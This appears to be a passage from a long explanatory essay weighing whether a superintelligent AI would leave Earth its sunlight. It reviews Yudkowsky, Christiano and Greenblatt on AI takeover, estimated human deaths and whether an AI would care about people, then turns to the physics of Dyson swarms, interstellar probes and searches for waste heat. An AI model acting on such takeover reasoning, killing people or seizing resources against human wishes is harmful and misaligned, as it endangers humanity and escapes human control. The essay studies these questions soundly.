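Some technology optimists argue that the solar system is so big that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky replies that an AI's ability to spare the sunlight does not mean that it will. Leaving a hole in a Dyson swarm for Earth's sunlight would reduce the AI's energy supply by a fraction of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. He compares this with asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77, the same share of his $170 billion, which Arnault could afford but would not necessarily give.

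Readers of Yudkowsky's essay on LessWrong objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at about $100 million, more than a million times the amount in question. The essayist Gwern Branwen answered that rich people give to causes they choose, such as the rebuilding of Notre-Dame, and that an AI would have no special reason to choose humans. Yudkowsky's narrower point was that wealth makes a gift possible, but the giver must still want to make it. If an AI did care about people, even a small solar system would have enough energy for them. Eight billion human bodies use about 800 gigawatts, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output, though growing their food takes much more.

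An AI might still care slightly about people. Christiano guesses that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on wild animals, fictional characters and gods they don't believe in. He sees no good reason to be confident that an AI trained by people on human writing would care less about them than that.

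Sparing people would probably set an advanced AI back mainly by delaying its expansion. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, estimates that keeping people alive would cause a delay of less than a month, and very likely less than a year. It estimates the loss at well under a billionth of everything the AI could eventually reach. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2017) gives a limit of about 16.7 billion light years on how far a probe leaving now could ever travel, because the universe is expanding. Each year of delay shortens that distance by about one light year. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so a year's delay loses 3 ÷ (16.7 × 10⁹), or 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, of the total and a month's delay loses 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, which is consistent with Greenblatt's estimate.

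These fractions are tiny, but they are fractions of an enormous amount, so it matters how "caring slightly" is measured. A reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 point and values its own use of a star at 1,000 points. Eight billion deaths would then be as bad as losing 8 million stars. The 4 billion reachable galaxies, each with 100 billion stars, contain 4 × 10²⁰ stars, and a month's delay would lose about 6 billion of them. This AI would therefore wait only about an hour, which is too short to save people, although the reader thought it would slow down to keep them alive. An AI that valued human survival at a billionth of everything it could achieve would wait more than five years, which is long enough to save them.

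Yudkowsky and Soares raise a different objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, arguing that an AI could care about people in ways that do them no good. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might edit people, much as human conservationists might edit nature to remove parasites that eat their hosts alive. It might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for everyone to die, or it might count all animals equally and build a paradise for nematode worms. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions, and conclude that few of the ways an AI could care about people are the right ones. Christiano replied to Soares on this point, arguing that humans often care about what weaker creatures actually want and that an AI's training might well produce the same habit.

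Greenblatt guesses there is about an 85 per cent chance that an AI that had seized power would have some small motive to keep people alive. He puts the chance that such a motive would not be enough at about 20 per cent, because the AI might be impatient, be caught in a race or never get round to acting on it. Including deaths during the takeover, he expects about half of all people to die, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. A commenter who accepted most of his reasoning put the chance of even slight concern for people at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Neither estimate of the AI's concern is based on experiments, and the gap between them suggests how little anyone knows about whether such an AI would care.

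### Could people trade for their sunlight?

Trade might protect people even from an AI that did not care about them. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50 hours to make the same. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs, both countries end up with the same food, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

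But the calculation assumes that Sylvania continues to exist and keeps its land. If Freedonia could take the land, it would compare what Sylvanians produce there with what it could produce there itself. When cars arrived, horses' work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. An AI would make the same comparison for Earth's sunlight, and to keep that sunlight, people would have to produce more of what the AI wanted than its own machines could with the same energy. That seems unlikely once machines do everything better.

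Trade is more promising before an AI is strong enough to take what it wants. Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that developers should make AIs very averse to risk, pay them for their work and create institutions that let people make credible contracts with them. A risk-averse AI would prefer a modest, certain payment to a small chance of controlling everything. The plan fails if developers cannot control the AI's attitude to risk, or if the AI becomes so powerful that taking over is no longer risky. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs are more likely to accept such deals, but once in power they would be less willing to wait while people reached safety.

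Soares and Christiano also consider whether an AI might keep people alive because it expected to meet aliens who cared about them, or because it hoped other powerful beings would treat it as it had treated humanity. Soares finds it plausible that an AI might sell records of people's brains to aliens, though most people would not call that survival.

### Expansion on human orders

Computing could spread into space even if no AI wanted it to, because people may order the expansion themselves. SpaceX already plans data centres in orbit. The Daily Grail quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as guessing that "a lot of the world gets covered in data centers over time". He also wondered whether people might put them in space instead, or build "a big Dyson sphere". The Rational Animations script ends with a call for humanity to take over the universe before aliens do.

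The demand for more computing could come from customers, investors and governments, with the AI only doing what it is told. Rivalry could keep the growth going even if nobody wanted it for its own sake, since a company or state that stopped would fall behind those that continued. The evidence for human demand is also stronger, because plans, permits and launch contracts already exist for human projects, whereas the case for an AI's own ambitions is mostly theoretical.

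*On Eating the Sun* (2025) treats the Sun as the best nearby supply of mass and energy for computers, and predicts that someone will take it apart even if humanity stays in charge. One commenter on the essay was baffled by how casually people discussed the idea. The commenter argued that most people under any vaguely democratic government would want to go on living on Earth in their own bodies, and that only something like a fanatical dictatorship would dismantle the Sun.

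A society that made that choice could still lose control of the outcome. Olson writes that even if advanced civilisations tended to be "monks who have forsaken all worldly gain", one carelessly designed superintelligence could expand in their place.

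## Would more computing mean spreading out or staying compact?

A superintelligence that wanted more computing would have to choose where to put it. Signals travel no faster than light, so communication between distant parts of a computer is slow, and some writers therefore expect advanced civilisations to build small, dense machines and stay close to them. Others expect them to move to the cold edges of planetary systems, or to gather resources and wait a trillion years before using them. Some of these arguments weaken the motive to expand, while others only affect where and when the computers would run.

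### Signal delay

The table shows how long light takes to cross computers of four sizes and how many cycles a chip running at a billion cycles per second would complete in that time.

| Computer | Light crosses it in | Chip cycles in that time |
|---|---|---|
| One metre across | 3.3 nanoseconds | 3 |
| As big as the Earth | 43 milliseconds | 43 million |
| Swarm with a radius of 1 au | 17 minutes | 10¹² |
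| Swarm with a radius of 550 au | 6 days | 5 × 10¹⁴ |

These are the longest delays. The average delay between two random points inside a solid sphere is just over half as long, according to *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a blog post by Anders Sandberg.

Lloyd measured the effect of delay by dividing the time a signal takes to cross a computer by the time one of its bits takes to flip. Light crosses his ultimate laptop in about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds, and each bit flips in about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ seconds, so a bit flips about ten billion times before anything on the far side can affect it. Shrinking the machine helps little, because packing the same energy into less space makes each bit flip faster. If the laptop were 10,000 times smaller in every direction, its bits would flip 1,000 times faster, and the ratio would fall only tenfold. The ratio drops below one only when the computer becomes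 a black hole.

A high ratio does no harm if the parts of a task rarely depend on each other's results. For example, in a search through possible proofs, each satellite can check its own share and report only what it finds. A satellite that works for a time w between exchanges that take a time d is busy for a fraction w/(w + d) of the time, if it has nothing else to do while it waits. In the 1 au swarm, satellites that exchange results once a day lose about 1 per cent of their time, while satellites that must wait for an answer after every second of work lose 99.9 per cent. Gildert's sequence would gain nothing from the swarm, because each of its numbers depends on the one before. If even 1 per cent of a task's steps must come one after another, no amount of hardware can make the whole task run more than 100 times faster than on a single processor.

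Minds probably fall somewhere in between. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg 1999), a study of very large computers, calculates a ratio like Lloyd's for the human brain and the internet, using the actual speed of signals in each. The ratio is about 1 for the brain, where nerve signals travel at roughly 100 metres per second, and about 3 for the internet. A program that thought like a person, and at the same speed, could spread over about 30,000 kilometres before delays slowed it down. By the same reasoning, one that thought a million times faster could be at most about 30 metres across.

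That limits the size of a single fast mind, but not how many there could be. A larger mind could also work at several speeds, as the brain does when it pulls a hand from a flame before the person is aware of the heat. Curtis and colleagues expect a star-sized mind to have fast local parts and a slow central one, with each region doing as much as it can before sharing results. Large amounts of data could travel on storage devices instead of by radio or laser. In their example, a swarm with a radius of one parsec (3.3 light years) surrounds a black hole of 10 million solar masses, and a courier takes about 30,000 years to orbit once. Sending a zettabyte (10²¹ bytes) over a link of a few billion bits per second would take about as long.

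### Sandberg's three designs

Sandberg illustrated the trade-offs with three imaginary computers. Zeus is a solid, diamond-like sphere somewhat larger than the Earth, Uranos is a swarm around the Sun, and Chronos is a ball of quark matter denser than a neutron star.

| | Zeus | Uranos | Chronos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | 9,000 km | 1 au | 100 km |
| Mass | 10²⁵ kg | 1.7 × 10²⁶ kg | 5 × 10³⁵ kg |
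| Temperature | 4 K | 395 K | 10⁹ K |
| Erasures per second | 2.6 × 10³² | 8 × 10⁴⁵ | 7 × 10⁵³ |
| Signal delay divided by switching time | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 7 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10²⁰ |

Wiring would fill nearly all of Zeus. Sandberg gave each processor, a block 0.3 millimetres wide, about 100 links, 1% of which run to distant parts of the sphere. The number of links grows with the sphere's volume, and the long links also get longer, so the total volume of the long links grows as the fourth power of the radius. In Zeus, they leave room for a layer of processors only 1,350 metres thick. That layer would hold about 5 × 10²⁸ blocks, a billionth of the number Sandberg stated, so his estimate of Zeus's speed is also a billion times too high.

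Heat is a worse problem. A sphere of radius r that releases P watts per cubic metre must radiate all of it from its surface, so

r = 3σT⁴/P

An Earth-sized computer at 300 K could release only 0.2 milliwatts of heat per cubic metre. The total would be 2.3 × 10¹⁷ watts, less than a billionth of the Sun's output. Using more power would require radiators far larger than the computer, with pipes to carry the heat out to them.

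Reversible logic allows a larger solid computer because only correcting errors has to release heat, but its maximum size depends on how often errors occur. Suppose a solid block at 300 K stores one bit for every ten atoms, and stray radiation or faults flip each bit once every 12 days. The heat from correcting these errors would limit the block to a radius of about 100 metres. With one error per bit every 30,000 years, the heat limit rises to about 100,000 kilometres, but gravity sets a lower limit because it would crush diamond in any solid sphere with a radius above about 9,800 kilometres.

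Uranos has 17 times the mass of Zeus but erases 3 × 10¹³ times as many bits per second. Part of the gap comes from Sandberg's choice to run Zeus at 4 K. At 300 K, Zeus could erase about 1.6 × 10³⁸ bits per second, but Uranos would still erase 50 million times as many. He suggested combining the two, with the swarm doing the processing and cold spheres like Zeus storing information in orbit outside it.

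Chronos is impossible because its mass would form a black hole with a radius of about 740,000 kilometres, thousands of times larger than the computer. Sandberg relied on fast rotation to prevent the collapse, but the matter would have to move thousands of times faster than light. A real neutron star, with a radius of about 10 kilometres, does not collapse, but if its parts switched as fast as nuclear reactions allow, they would go through more than 10¹⁹ steps while light crossed it. A very dense computer is therefore physically small, but more spread out than a Dyson swarm when size is measured by how many steps each computer completes while light crosses it.

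### The case for staying small

The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Against the Empire* (2008) that advanced civilisations are more likely to improve what they have than to expand, and so to remain compact. He and Robert Bradbury, the designer of the Matrioshka brain, had already made a historical case for this in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (2006), which compares a typical advanced civilisation to a city-state. They count no more than two dozen empires in human history, against countless city-states in Greece, India, Italy, Mexico and elsewhere, and blame the fall of every empire partly on its disregard for limits on resources and communication.

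Counting states makes expansion look rarer than it was, because one empire can absorb hundreds of cities. Rome began as a city-state. Empires also struggled because they had to govern distant people with their own aims, whereas solar collectors need only maintenance. The comparison with empires is more useful for distant copies of an AI, which might well resemble rebellious provinces.

The futurist John Smart goes further with his transcension hypothesis. Vidal (2011), in *Black Holes*, describes Smart's view that technology does more and more with less space, time, energy and matter. Smart expects this trend to end with civilisations living inside black holes, where nobody outside could see them.

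Vidal replies that people have steadily become more efficient while using more energy. He expects efficiency to hold back growth in energy use only where energy is scarce. Efficiency can also strengthen the motive to expand, since a civilisation that can do more with a star's light gains more from each extra star. The same reply applies to Ćirković's argument. An efficient computer removes the need for more energy only if its owner wants a fixed amount of computing. An owner who always wants more could perfect one compact computer and build a copy at every star.

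### Computing at black holes

Vidal thinks black holes might attract intelligent life for many reasons. A civilisation could take energy from a black hole's spin, study extreme physics there, get rid of waste in it, or use it as the densest possible computer. As computers, though, black holes have the drawbacks Lloyd found, such as small memory. Their advantage is that every part can influence every other within a single step.

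A computer powered by a black hole would also have to be spread out. The gas falling into a very large black hole can shine as brightly as tens of billions of Suns. Curtis and colleagues calculate that around a black hole of a million solar masses, taking in gas at about its maximum steady rate, equipment would have to be about one parsec away to stay at 300 K. Light would take six and a half years to cross the swarm. Computers could come within about 100 au of the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, but only because it gives off less than a millionth of its maximum power.

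Black holes would be very cold places to dump heat, as Wei Dai hoped, but small ones can't absorb much. A black hole with the Sun's mass is only 6 kilometres across, so a surrounding shell at 300 K could radiate only about 3 × 10¹¹ watts into it, even counting the rays that its gravity bends inward. That is around a sixtieth of humanity's energy use. The limit grows with the square of the hole's mass, so a much larger black hole could absorb far more, but the nearest known one with millions of solar masses is at the centre of the galaxy.

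A civilisation that settled at a black hole could still control a large part of its galaxy. Curtis and colleagues describe a "Spread and Suppress" strategy, in which a mind races to reach its galaxy's central black hole first and then keeps everyone else away. It might also push nearby stars into the black hole as fuel.

### Moving to the cold

Ćirković and Bradbury, according to Garrett, expected intelligent machines to migrate to the cold outer parts of the galaxy, where erasing a bit can release less heat.

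Most of this benefit is available around a computer's own star, where moving from 300 K to the 12 K region allows 25 times as many erasures per joule. Garrett estimates that starlight keeps the temperature in the Milky Way's disc at about 3.5 to 4 K, compared with 2.7 K far from any galaxy. Leaving the disc would therefore add at most 50 per cent to the number of erasures per joule, and would require a journey of thousands of light years. Colder computers also need more matter, because their radiators have to be much larger. If energy is scarcer than material, cold is a good reason to build hundreds of astronomical units from a star, but a poor reason to cross the galaxy.

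### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that a civilisation wanting as much computing as possible should gather resources, go dormant and use them in the distant future, when the universe will be much colder than any place in it is today. They call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer, and propose it as a reason nobody has seen any aliens.

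As the universe expands, the temperature of the microwave background will eventually halve about every 12 billion years. It can't fall for ever, because the accelerating expansion produces faint radiation at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that the background will reach this floor in about 1.4 trillion years. Each joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can at today's 2.7 K. At that rate, converting the Earth's mass into energy would power more computing than converting the whole observable universe today.

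In practice the gain from waiting would be far smaller, because a working computer's waste heat keeps it warmer than the sky. At the floor temperature, even a civilisation 330 million light years across would take about 10¹⁷ years to get rid of the heat from one erasure. There may also be a deadline, because some theories predict that protons decay, which would eventually destroy all ordinary matter. Suppose a civilisation of that size used up the ordinary matter of a supercluster of galaxies within 10³³ years. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that its temperature would be 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K, so waiting would multiply its computing by about 360,000 instead of 10³⁰.

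A civilisation that planned to wait before computing would still have reason to expand first. More matter would let it perform more bit erasures whenever it began, and latecomers could take whatever it left unclaimed. In this scenario, the civilisation expands quickly, stops, and leaves automatic guards to keep out rivals and prevent its own members from computing early. It could let the stars burn in the meantime and lose little, because a star turns only about 0.07 per cent of its mass into light over its lifetime.

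### Waste heat has other places to go

*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) rejects the idea that erasing bits takes fewer resources if one waits. Erasing a bit means moving its entropy somewhere else, and that entropy can go into matter that has not yet reached its maximum entropy, rather than into the sky. Each bit of entropy that such matter can still absorb allows one erasure, whether now or in a trillion years.

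For example, two metal blocks might start at 600 K and 300 K, with each needing 1,000 joules to warm by 1 K. An ideal engine can use the heat flowing between them to power erasures, and release the heat from the erasures into the cooler block. By the time both blocks reach 450 K, the computer has erased 1.2 × 10²⁵ bits. None of the heat has gone into the sky, so the sky's temperature makes no difference. The blocks still hold all the energy they started with, and their owner can use it again when the sky is colder. With ideal engines, the total number of erasures is the same as if the owner had waited and done them all at the end.

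Bennett and colleagues agree that waiting would help a civilisation, but only once it controlled all the matter it could reach and had let that matter settle to one temperature. By waiting, it could perform a number of erasures inversely proportional to the final temperature. It would gain almost nothing by running its engines after every slight cooling of the sky, because the number of erasures from each drop in temperature is proportional to the square of the drop. But even then, it could trap some of the background radiation in insulated boxes and put its waste entropy there. Building the boxes takes matter, so a civilisation in a cooling universe has an extra reason to take control of matter, including cold, inert matter that would otherwise be useless.

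This argument is thermodynamically sound but assumes nearly perfect engines and insulation. A real swarm that radiated into open space at 300 K would lose that heat for good, which Bennett and colleagues compare to eating the seed corn. But sunlight can't be saved, so waiting is a serious option mainly for fuel that can be stored, such as hydrogen in a gas planet. The two groups disagree about when a civilisation should use its resources, but both give it a reason to secure them early.

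### Diminishing returns and cheaper computing

Under Wright's fourth-root law, doubling the computing of a complete swarm around one star takes 16 times the material. Adding an equal swarm around a second, similar star also doubles the computing, but takes only twice the material in total. Diminishing returns at one star are therefore a reason to expand to another. Diminishing returns weaken the motive to expand only when they apply to the AI's aim itself, as they do for an AI that has to keep one building at 20 °C.

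Cheap reversible computing weakens the motive for any fixed task, because the AI might do the whole job with the energy available on Earth. If its aims have no limit, it could still use more, since reversible computing is never entirely free. Running slowly reduces friction, but Bennett and colleagues point out that errors keep occurring all the while. If a step lasts t seconds, its total cost in entropy is

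a/t + bt

where a depends on friction and b on the rate of errors. The cost is lowest at t = √(a/b), and a computer that runs more slowly than this loses more to errors than it saves in friction. Every operation therefore has a minimum cost, and twice the energy still buys twice the computing. Running slowly also takes more hardware for the same output, so an AI with reversible computers might care less about sunlight and more about rock.

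### Could distant copies become rivals?

An AI that sent copies of itself to other stars would have little control over them. Sending a question to even the nearest star and getting an answer would take 8.5 years. For a mind that thought a thousand times faster than a person, the wait would feel like 8,500 years. In that time a copy could learn different things, redesign itself and develop different goals. Curtis and colleagues think that even a single swarm might turn into an ecosystem of competing minds, and that one part might reveal its location when the rest wanted to hide.

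Sandberg and colleagues assume that a civilisation can solve such problems, but admit that this is hard to judge. They suggest that agreements made before launch could hold after contact ends if the colonies were built to enforce them. Exact digital copies that regularly checked one another would also drift less than human colonies do. But comparing a copy with its original design can only show whether it has changed, not whether a change it made after learning something new was an improvement or a betrayal.

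The danger from a rebel copy would depend on whether it could attack. Defenders have an advantage because everything they own is already in place, while an attacker has to carry its weapons between the stars. But Sandberg and colleagues note that the forces converging on a single target can grow with the square of time, as the call to attack reaches more distant bases. In about 100 billion years, cosmic expansion will have moved clusters of galaxies too far apart to reach each other, which would protect each cluster from the rest but also end any project they shared.

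The risk of creating rivals gives an AI a reason to stay in one planetary system, especially if it values knowledge or experience only when all its parts can share it. But if it stays, a rival civilisation might take the resources left behind, and a single disaster could destroy a computer that had no copy elsewhere. The AI could reduce the risk of rebellion by sending out simple machines that gather energy and material but can't change their own instructions.

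Distrusting its copies would do much less to stop an AI from using the rest of the solar system. Even in a swarm with a radius of 550 au, messages from the most distant parts would reach it within about six days. It could take Mercury apart and surround the Sun with machines without leaving any of them to act independently for years.

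## How far could the expansion reach, and is there any sign of it elsewhere?

An AI that trusted its copies could send them far beyond the nearest stars. Armstrong and Sandberg used a simple calculation to estimate that reaching other galaxies would take six hours of the Sun's output. Their estimate depends mostly on how small a self-copying machine can be.

### The launch calculation

A fixed launcher powered by the swarm, such as a long row of electromagnets, would accelerate each probe, so the probe needs no fuel to set off. It does need fuel to stop. Armstrong and Sandberg give it a rocket for this and ignore other brakes, such as magnetic sails. If the exhaust leaves at speed u, a probe that starts braking with mass m₀ and ends with only its payload m₁ can lose a speed of

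Δv = c tanh[(u/c) ln(m₀/m₁)]

A rocket that fuses deuterium with tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen, turns less than 0.4 per cent of its fuel's mass into energy. That gives an exhaust speed of 8.4 per cent of the speed of light. To stop from 80 per cent of light speed, a probe with this rocket needs a total mass of about 450,000 kilograms for each kilogram of payload. A 30-gram payload therefore needs a probe of 13.6 tonnes, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 15.

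Launching 15 tonnes at that speed takes (γ − 1)mc² of energy, which is 9 × 10²⁰ joules when γ is 5/3. The plan sends two probes to each of 760 million galaxies, so the total is 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. If the swarm delivers a third of the Sun's output and the launcher passes on half of that, the probes receive 6.3 × 10²⁵ watts. Supplying the total energy at that rate takes 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

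| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass at launch | Galaxies reached | Launch time, 30 g payload | Launch time, 500 t payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 t | 1.2 × 10⁸ | 30 minutes | 940 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 t | 7.6 × 10⁸ | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 × 10⁹ | 2.3 hours | 4,400 years |
| None | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 × 10⁹ | 24 minutes | 750 years |

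The masses in the table are for the 30-gram payload. The last row relies on the expansion of the universe to slow a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it, so this method suits only the most distant targets. The antimatter row assumes that making antimatter takes no more energy than the antimatter contains, but present accelerators are many orders of magnitude less efficient than that.

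Faster probes reach more galaxies because cosmic expansion is carrying the targets away. At half the speed of light, a probe could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 4 billion light years away. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, the limit is 13 billion light years. The 4 billion galaxies within that distance are about 2 per cent of the bright galaxies in the observable universe.

Dust is a serious danger on such journeys. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can fold itself to a cross-section of one square centimetre. They estimate that about 31 probes would have to set off towards the most distant galaxies for one to arrive, and they allow for 40. The number needed rises exponentially with the density of dust, so ten times as many dangerous grains would raise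 it from 31 to nearly 10¹⁵. Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of the plan.

The fuel would also have to last for billions of years. Half of any stock of tritium decays in 12 years. The uranium in the fission rocket has a half-life of 700 million years, but a probe travelling at half the speed of light to a galaxy a billion light years away would still arrive with less than a fifth of it left. The probe could instead burn deuterium alone, which does not decay. If it burned completely, it would release about as much energy per kilogram as a mix of deuterium and tritium, but it is harder to ignite. A probe could also carry thorium, which has a half-life of 14 billion years, and turn it into a usable form of uranium before braking. Either option would complicate a rocket that already has to weigh a million times as much as its cargo.

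### Thirty grams or 500 tonnes

The 30-gram payload has to include an AI, its instructions and arms for handling material. Armstrong and Sandberg base the figure on living things. The smallest acorns weigh a gram, and each can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. DNA stores about 10²¹ bits per gram, so the instructions need to weigh only a few grams.

An acorn is good evidence that a small object can direct the building of a large one. But it grows in soil, with air, water and suitable chemicals, and it does not have to make computer chips or rocket engines, so it is poor evidence that 30 grams is enough on a bare asteroid. The 500-tonne figure comes from a design published in 1980 by the engineer Robert Freitas, whose probe would have taken 500 years to copy itself.

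A 500-tonne payload is about 17 million times as heavy as a 30-gram one, and the rocket, the launch energy and the launch time all grow in proportion. Each fusion probe would weigh 250 million tonnes. The whole fleet would weigh about 4 × 10²⁰ kilograms, a fifth of the mass of the asteroid belt, and nearly all of that would be fuel. If the fuel were deuterium, the fleet would need about 8,000 times as much as Earth's oceans contain, so the fuel would have to come from the giant planets.

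Armstrong and Sandberg point out that even 11,400 years is short compared with a journey of billions of years. But the payload's mass still affects who could start the expansion. A small group that controlled a thousandth of the swarm could launch the fusion probes in about eight months if the payloads were 30 grams each, but would need 11 million years if they were 500 tonnes each. In practice, most of the civilisation would have to agree to a project with the heavier payloads.

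On arrival, each probe would build its own swarm and launch probes to the stars of its new galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg expect two or three generations of copies to reach nearly every star. That leaves fewer chances for the copies' goals to drift than spreading from one star to the next would.

### Total computing in the reachable universe

Bostrom estimated in *Superintelligence* that probes could reach 6 × 10¹⁸ stars at half the speed of light and 2 × 10²⁰ at 99 per cent. He assumed that a swarm around each star performs 10⁴⁷ operations per second, which is about what the Sun's output allows at the Landauer limit and room temperature. If a typical star shines for 10¹⁸ seconds, the total for the larger number of stars is about 10⁸⁵ operations.

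An inventory by Sandberg and colleagues gives a way to check this. It lists the mass that civilisations expanding at different speeds could reach.

| Kind of matter | Within reach at 50% of light speed | Within reach at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Planets and other solid bodies | 7 × 10⁴⁵ kg | 2.7 × 10⁴⁷ kg |
| Stars | 5 × 10⁴⁸ kg | 1.9 × 10⁵⁰ kg |
| Gas inside galaxies | 1.7 × 10⁴⁸ kg | 6 × 10⁴⁹ kg |
| Gas between galaxies | 9 × 10⁴⁹ kg | 3.2 × 10⁵¹ kg |
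| Dark matter | 5 × 10⁵⁰ kg | 1.9 × 10⁵² kg |

If the stars in the last column radiate 0.07 per cent of their mass as light over their lives, they give off 1.2 × 10⁶⁴ joules, enough for 4 × 10⁸⁴ bit erasures at 300 K. This is close to Bostrom's figure, which is based on the number of stars instead of their mass. Both figures assume a complete swarm around every star and computers that work at the Landauer limit.

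Much larger totals are possible in theory if the computers run colder and turn matter entirely into energy. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilisation that computes at 10⁻⁸ K and uses up the ordinary matter of a single supercluster of galaxies. It could perform 10⁹³ erasures, but only if protons last the roughly 6 × 10⁴⁴ years this would take. For the version that finishes within 10³³ years, the paper gives 10⁸⁰ erasures, but its listed power, lifetime and temperature imply about 10⁹⁰.

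Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, calculated how much energy anyone could ever gather in one place. Machines would travel outwards at nearly the speed of light, convert the matter they met into radiation and beam it home. Because the universe expands during the trip out and back, only matter within half the distance to the cosmic horizon, an eighth of the volume, is worth collecting. The radiation also loses seven-eighths of its energy on average as the expansion stretches it on the way back. The energy that arrives is therefore 1/64 of the energy of all the matter inside the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

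At the universe's final temperature of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K, that energy could process 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. If the machines instead computed where they were and sent only their results home, they would process about a sixth as many bits, because each would have limited time before losing contact. Krauss and Starkman note that computing power that doubled every 18 months would reach the limit within about 600 years, since 400 doublings multiply any quantity by 10¹²⁰.

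The totals of 10⁸⁵ and 10¹²⁰ differ mainly because of temperature. Krauss and Starkman's energy supply is only about 3,000 times the stars' lifetime output, but their computer is 10³² times colder than one at 300 K. Their result also assumes that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. If it grows stronger, the limit is much lower. If it is weakening, as results from the DESI galaxy survey hinted in 2025, probes might reach more than any of these estimates allow. Bostrom's total is the most useful for forecasting because it requires only starlight and computers at ordinary temperatures.

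### The cost of delay

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that every delay in settling space loses an enormous number of possible lives. He assumed that the local supercluster has 10¹³ stars, that each could power 10⁴² operations per second, and that a human mind needs 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ minds at once. If each lived for a century, a delay of one century would lose 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ per second.

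A civilisation that delays expanding loses the starlight it could have used and the galaxies that pass out of reach in the meantime. The Sun radiates about one ten-billionth of its lifetime output each year. For a civilisation that could turn matter directly into energy, the loss of starlight is negligible, and cosmic expansion causes the greater loss. At the rate given earlier, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the total per year, it puts roughly one of the 4 billion reachable galaxies out of reach each year.

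Bostrom concluded that reducing risk matters more than expanding quickly. A catastrophe that prevented expansion would lose everything, while a year's delay would lose only a tiny fraction. He estimated that cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The fraction above gives about 50 million. An AI with no rivals could reason in the same way and take its time, but an AI that expected competition could not.

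### Searching for waste heat

Other civilisations have had plenty of time to do all this. About three-quarters of the Milky Way's stars that could have planets with complex life are older than the Sun, according to an estimate that Armstrong and Sandberg cite. They also calculated how many galaxies are close enough for probes to have reached us by now. The number is 2.6 million if the probes left 2 billion years ago at half the speed of light, and 388 million if they left 5 billion years ago at 99 per cent of the speed of light. The Fermi paradox is the contrast between these opportunities and the lack of any visible visitor, and including other galaxies makes that lack much harder to explain.

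Distant expanders might still be visible by their waste heat, which should make a star with a swarm, or a galaxy full of such stars, look unusually bright in the infrared.

In 2015, Roger Griffith, Jason Wright and colleagues used data from NASA's infrared satellite WISE to look for galaxies where civilisations capture much of the starlight. Of about 100,000 galaxies, none gave off more than 85 per cent of its starlight as waste heat in the range WISE could see. Only 50 were bright enough in the infrared for the share to exceed half, and warm dust can produce the same glow naturally. This is good evidence against civilisations that use nearly all the light of a nearby galaxy, but much weaker evidence against partial use, because a galaxy with energy-collecting swarms around a tenth of its stars would not stand out.

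Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University in Sweden, looks for partial swarms around single stars. Its 2024 search (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, *Project Hephaistos*) started with about 5 million stars within 1,000 light years and kept the 320,000 that WISE had detected at its two longest wavelengths. The team compared each star with 220,745 models of stars partly surrounded by swarms, and about 11,000 fitted a model well. A neural network then removed stars in glowing clouds of dust, and further checks removed young stars, faint signals and blurred images. Seven candidates remained, all small red stars. Each appeared to be turning roughly 7 to 17 per cent of its light into heat at 100 to 275 K.

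In the third *Project Hephaistos* paper (2026), Korn, Suazo and colleagues found that the stars themselves are ordinary. They examined the original seven and three similar stars, and saw no sign that any was young enough to have a disc of gas and dust left over from its birth. That ruled out one natural explanation but left others, including a galaxy that happened to lie behind the star. WISE blurs together everything within 6 to 12 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so a star and a distant galaxy could easily appear as one object in its images.

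In 2025, radio observations revealed the first case of a background galaxy contaminating the data on a Dyson sphere candidate. The radio source near candidate G was a galaxy with an active black hole, more than 5 arcseconds from the star, and this galaxy also produced the extra infrared light. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) then checked the other nine stars in older images. It found strong evidence of contamination for B and C, weaker evidence for A, H and J, and no obvious sign of it for D, E, F and I.

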